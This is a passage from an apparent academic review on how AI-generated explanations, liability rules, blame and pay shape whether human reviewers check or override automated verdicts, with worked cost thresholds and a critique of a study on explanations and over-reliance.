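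Combining these results with the checking formula suggests that checkable reasons could matter most where the developer is liable, though the model itself doesn't include stated reasons. Suppose a harmful error leads to $1,000 in compensation and does $50 worth of damage to the operator's reputation. If the error rate is 1% and a check costs $0.50, checking is worthwhile when L, the operator's loss from an error, exceeds $62.50. A liable operator would lose $1,050 and therefore checks. If the developer is liable instead, the operator would lose only the $50 and doesn't check. A checkable reason that cuts the cost of a check to $0.10 lowers the threshold to $12.50, so the operator then checks even when only reputation is at risk.

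The operators in De Chiara and colleagues' work judge the risk correctly. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, consider operators who overestimate an algorithm's accuracy, as someone might after reading a persuasive reason. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, examine how a manufacturer and an inattentive user should share liability. When the operator is a company, all these rules affect the individual reviewer only through her pay, discipline or reputation.

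### Do reasons shift responsibility to the system?

A reason may also change how responsible a reviewer feels. A moderator who sees only the label "hateful" has to supply her own justification for removing a post. If the system also gives a rationale, she may feel that the decision is the system's and that she is therefore less to blame if it is a mistake.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered before and after seeing an AI's verdict, which was right half the time. For 102 of them, the verdict came with a chart of the features that had influenced it. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so following the advice made their answers slightly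 worse overall.

Afterwards, participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility for the outcome. Those who found it more transparent tended to hold it more responsible, and those who held it more responsible had adopted more of its wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage over-reliance by leading people to shift responsibility to the AI.

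The randomised comparison gives this only weak support. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but their correlations with responsibility (0.10) and with adopting wrong answers (0.11) were too small to be significant with 200 people. The rest of the proposed causal chain relies on ratings collected after the task, so people who had often followed the AI may have called it responsible because they had followed it. To test which causes which, researchers would have to vary how responsible people are, for instance by telling half of them that they will have to defend their decisions.

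The study also reports that transparency directly reduced the adoption of wrong answers when trust and responsibility were held constant. Without that adjustment, people who rated the AI as more transparent adopted slightly more wrong answers. The ratings of transparency, trust and responsibility overlapped so much that their effects are hard to separate, so the direct benefit is uncertain too.

### Blame for one kind of error

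Accountability improves judgement only if reviewers answer for both kinds of mistake. Once a reviewer has looked at the case and the reason, and again takes p as the probability that the verdict is wrong, she does best for herself by overriding the system when:

p × blame for accepting a wrong verdict > (1 − p) × blame for overriding a right one

In the second fraud experiment described earlier, blocking a legitimate $100 order cost the retailer $80 and approving a fraudulent one cost $300. If the retailer blamed analysts in proportion to these costs, they should override a fraud flag when they are more than 79% sure it is wrong (300 / (300 + 80) ≈ 0.79).

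Suppose managers blame an analyst for every fraud she approves but never hear about the legitimate customers she blocks. She is then safest if she accepts every fraud flag. If the only complaints come from blocked customers, she is safest if she overrides every flag. Either way, she can avoid all blame without checking the flags, so even the clearest reason for a flag is of no use to her.

Less lopsided blame can also cancel the effect of a reason. If managers treat an approved fraud as ten times worse than it is, the analyst needs to be more than 97% sure that a flag is wrong before she overrides it. Suppose the stated reason shows that the system mistook a customer's holiday for a theft, and her estimate that the flag is wrong rises from 50% to 90%. The retailer would want her to approve the payment, but she still declines it, as she would have without the reason.

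A security analyst who fears blame for a missed attack will readily accept the verdict "malicious" and resist the verdict "benign". Her overall acceptance rate could still look normal.

Procedures, like blame, can discourage one choice more than another. Doctors often have to explain overriding a drug alert but not accepting it, which makes overriding more troublesome. Matschak and colleagues suggest the reverse rule, which would require people to justify abandoning their own judgement for the AI's. Either rule could change how readily people accept the AI's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

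### Pay and reasons together

Of the experiments described here, only the maze experiment with rewards of 1 cent and 50 cents varied both pay and reasons. Holstein and colleagues varied pay but gave no reasons, Agarwal and colleagues varied the AI's confidence while keeping pay the same, and Matschak and colleagues varied reasons but measured only responsibility. Claims about how incentives change the effect of a stated reason are therefore largely inferred from theory and from experiments that studied incentives or reasons but not both.

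The checking formula predicts that a good reason will change whether a reviewer checks only when the stakes are intermediate, and researchers could test this. With an error rate of 5% and a check that reveals 80% of errors, a check costing $0.50 is worthwhile if the reviewer would lose more than $12.50 by missing an error. If a good reason cuts the cost to $0.10, that threshold falls to $2.50. A reviewer who would lose $1 won't check in either case, and one who would lose $20 will check in both, but one who would lose $5 will check only when given the reason. An experiment that compared only very low and very high stakes could miss this effect, so it would need at least one level in between.

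Higher stakes will probably do less to make a reviewer check for errors when the stated reason is persuasive. If the reason convinces her that the error rate is 0.5% when it is really 5%, she won't think a $0.50 check is worthwhile until a missed error costs her $125.
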